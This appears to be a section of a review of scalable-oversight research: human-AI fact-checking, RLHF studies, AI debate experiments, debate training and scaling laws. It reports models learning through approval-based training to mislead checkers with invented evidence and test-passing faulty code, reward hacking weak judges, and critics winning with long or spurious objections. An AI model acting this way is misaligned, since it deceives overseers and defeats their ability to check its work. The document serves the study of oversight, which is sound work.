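Dividing the work between people and an AI fact-checker did beat the AI alone in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Both checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. The AI's reliability on each sentence could be estimated by having it judge the sentence up to 50 times and measuring how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

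Help from the AI raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, but only when raters saw the web pages it had found and the passages it had picked out, without its opinion. This made them more accurate on sentences that the AI had judged correctly and no less accurate on the others. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they went along with its mistakes.

With practice, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the evidence no longer affected their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The method also depends on the AI being less consistent where it is wrong. It would miss errors that the AI makes consistently, and a deceptive AI could give the same false verdict every time.

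### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In these experiments, nobody had trained the AI to win over the people checking it. But developers routinely train models on human approval through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly.

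Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this kind of training affects human checkers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Checkers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

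| Task and what the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: predicted approval of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks themselves. In the first row's experiment, checkers ended up misjudging 58.5% of all answers, worse than tossing a coin. They spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the untrained models', so they weren't putting in less effort.

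Before training, the models' errors were often easy to spot because the models contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they invented more plausible evidence and kept to one line of argument. Their programs became harder to read, so checkers relied on running a few tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of predicted approval, the models misled people far less often.

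This result is direct evidence for the worry that training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. However, the models were small, and the reviewers were hurried and couldn't question them. Questioning might have exposed some of the evidence the models invented, but a model trained on approval of whole conversations could also learn to answer questions in ways that win approval.

### Whether people notice that an AI system is unreliable

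In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn from experience how far to trust an AI system. Participants answered 30 puzzles, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor before answering again. The advisor was usually GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a given answer. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants and never with others.

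When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable advisor much more, following it 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see the correct answers, the conversations gave them almost no sign of which advisor they had. The advisor that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

Feedback didn't fully protect them either. For 123 students in the first experiment, the last conversation was about a puzzle they were unsure of. Even those who had just seen the advisor be wrong four times in a row accepted its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% by chance. They noticed that it was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or trying to mislead them. These conversations averaged little more than a minute, so the students barely questioned it, and more persistent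 questioning might have worked better.

Without such feedback, Goldman's advice to judge experts by their track records is of little use. The results also matter for Anthropic's experiment, where participants saw the right answer after every question. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second half, so they may have learned little from seeing the answers, but people who never see them could do considerably worse.

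People's confidence in their answers is also a poor warning that an AI is misleading them. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant that had been accurate until the researchers secretly swapped it for a deceptive one. When people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the accuracy of their answers fell to about 20%, but people were about as confident as before.

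*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know" and instead gave wrong answers with more confidence. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked the AI less often, overruled it more often and got more answers right, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI to ask.

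## Experiments in which a judge hears opposed AI systems

A person who questions a single AI system has to notice its errors and omissions herself, whereas in a debate a second system has an incentive to point them out. To test whether this helps, researchers give the debaters some advantage over the judge, and the results depend heavily on which advantage they choose.

In some experiments the judge lacks information. For example, the debaters have read a story and she hasn't. If one of them quotes a passage that settles the question, software can confirm that the passage is in the story, so she learns something without having to trust either debater. In other experiments she lacks ability. She can see the whole problem, perhaps a page of algebra, but the debaters are better at solving it. One of them can tell her that line 7 is wrong, but she still has to work out whether it is.

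### Judges who have not read the story

The first experiments used hard questions about the long stories in QuALITY, a benchmark that Anthropic also used. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers before human judges who lacked full access to the text. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither one nor two rounds of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

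Longer debates worked better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judge had not read the story, but she could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation verified by the software.

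Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. For each argument, a model wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive one. Both groups compared debate with consultancy in which the researchers assign the answer that the consultant argues for.

| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Judge alone |
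|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

GPT-4 did badly in 2023 partly because it kept repeating quotations it had already given in the debate. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued alone for a right one. Human consultants who defended wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

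The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. However, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked evidence in the story. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer such mistakes, though they accept that dishonest debaters would improve too.

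Khan's group tested this by comparing debaters of different skill, which they measured by how often a model judge sided with each debater. Judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive. This supports the hope behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can trust the quotations. Khan's group warns that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out.

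Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Khan's group found this surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. The useful questioning in these debates seems to have come from the opposing debater.

None of these results shows that debate is better than believing an AI system that chooses its own answer. In the tests with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. If it had defended whichever answer it thought right, a judge who always believed it would have scored about that much, which is more than either group of judges scored with debate. The comparison with the human judges is rough because they had a somewhat different set of questions. Assigned consultancy better represents an AI system that may be lying, because such a system may not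 defend the answer it believes.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of advantage directly, using weaker language models as judges. On three of their nine sets of questions, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges who heard a debate were more accurate than judges who answered alone without the text, but no more accurate than judges who could read it. On the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters did. Judges there were little or no more accurate with a debate than when they answered alone.

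The experiments also included *open debate*, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, and much better when it had chosen wrongly. Whether open debate improves overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose adding an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 20 when the AI is wrong. Her overall accuracy rises only if the AI is wrong more than one time in six. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, her accuracy falls by almost 4 points. Adding an opponent might still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

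*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, using newer models. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem and the solution and judged whether the solution was right.

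The table shows how much the judge's score changed when a critic took part. The score, macro-F1, is the average of how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
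|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first pairing was only 7.3 points. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. Since every pairing had both features or neither, the experiment can't show which matters more.

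So debate can help a judge that lacks ability, but the gain came entirely from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. A critic who supplies an input that makes a program fail has already given the judge something easy to check, so this experiment hardly tested how debate is supposed to work in theory, which is by narrowing a dispute over many rounds until the judge can settle what is left.

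Other results also suggest that the back-and-forth adds little. In *double consultancy*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. Recchia and colleagues report that this was the strongest baseline in a 2024 study that trained models to debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models try to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. Weak model judges did better with this method than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. But cooperation removes the safeguard that debate is meant to provide, because a dishonest system could persuade the other to agree with it.

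### People judging subjects they know little about

More recent experiments with human judges use facts about the world, which people may already have opinions on. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with different beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Hearing a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. With debate, people reached 70.1% accuracy, and language models told to judge as people of particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

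*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with no hidden text to quote from. The judges were not experts, and roughly half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

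Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With a consultant whose answer the researchers had assigned, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its improvement only brought it up to chance. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, neither the 9-point difference between the two final scores nor the debate group's lead over chance is statistically significant.

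Confidence gave some indication of who was right. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% had chosen correctly. In the story debates of Khan and colleagues, the figure was 94% at the same level of confidence. Combining people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

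Model judges gave mixed results in the same debates. Without an initial instruction to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A developer who replaces human judges with cheap models can't assume that debate will help those models too.

Human judges can do badly even when they lack only information. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), language models argued over which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. The debaters were told to stick to the story's facts, but the 369 judges had not read it and could learn those facts only from the debaters.

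In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies or relying on an early impression. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of the judges could tell which side had been rewritten. The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten versions that had swayed at least one of six language models.

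Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, the experiment used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories. About equal numbers of people judged each story, so overall accuracy was about 52%, hardly better than chance. The experiment had no consultancy group or unaided group for comparison.

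The judges in Khan's experiment did much better than Liu's, and verified quotations are one likely reason. Khan's judges had also been trained and selected by a test, while each of Liu's decided a single case after one practice round.

### Training a model on the judge's verdicts

Debate's inventors intended it as a way to train AI systems. Experiments with debaters that weren't trained this way can't show how far a system would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses during training, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to do.

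In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy during training was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the rewards came from the correct answers.

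The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used model judges, so they don't show which weaknesses a critic would find in human judges.

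### How success changes with the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play each other at several games, including debate. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to defeat oversight. These are Elo ratings, like those of chess players. An overseer rated *J* beats an opponent rated *D* with probability

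1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

They then related each rating to the model's general ability *g*, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which chatbot's answers users prefer. The curve they fitted has three parts:

- Below some level *g*₁, the model is too weak to play, and its rating stays at a constant *E*₁.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, its rating is *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁), so each extra point of general ability adds *α* points of skill at the game.
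- Above *g*₂, further ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses.

In the debate game, a judge read a debate between two models and won by choosing the right answer. The judge's rating rose with its general ability, but the debaters' rating stayed flat as theirs increased, likely because making both debaters stronger helps the honest one about as much as the dishonest one. The fitted lines therefore predict that a wider gap in ability makes the judge win less often if the gap comes from a weaker judge, but not if it comes from stronger debaters. The main result used questions about common misconceptions. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth the judge's rating also barely rose.

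The paper also reports a 51.7% success rate for debate under *nested oversight* at a gap of 400 points in general ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Debate's rate is the highest of any game in the paper, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

These results are weak evidence about people, because every player was a language model and nobody knows where a person would fall on the curve. The models covered a range of only about 300 points, so the flat line for debaters may not hold for far stronger systems. Even if it does, success in the fit still depends on the judge's ability, and people don't become more able with each new generation of models. The game also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other.

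### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

In all these experiments, a verdict counts as correct whatever the judge's reason for it. With two options, a judge who guesses is right half the time. Human judges scored 88% in Khan's debates and 57.6% in Carro's. If they either found the decisive reason or guessed, they found it in about 76% of Khan's debates and about 15% of Carro's.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a checker that rejects a flawed solution has found the real error. They collected worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and experts recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones. Language models then judged, without any debate, whether each solution was correct, and named the error in any they rejected. Another language model decided whether that error matched the one the experts had recorded.

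On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the first error. An experimenter who looked only at verdicts would have missed this difference. On medical questions chosen for their difficulty, a single clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80% for the best model.

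The hardest test used arguments that gave the right verdict on whether a computer program worked but were wrong about its errors. The best model explained the flaw in the argument 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time, though the experts often disagreed about what the flaw was. A critic in a debate can likewise attack a wrong answer with a false objection. If the judge accepts the objection, the experimenter records a correct verdict, and a developer who trains on that verdict rewards the critic for the false objection.
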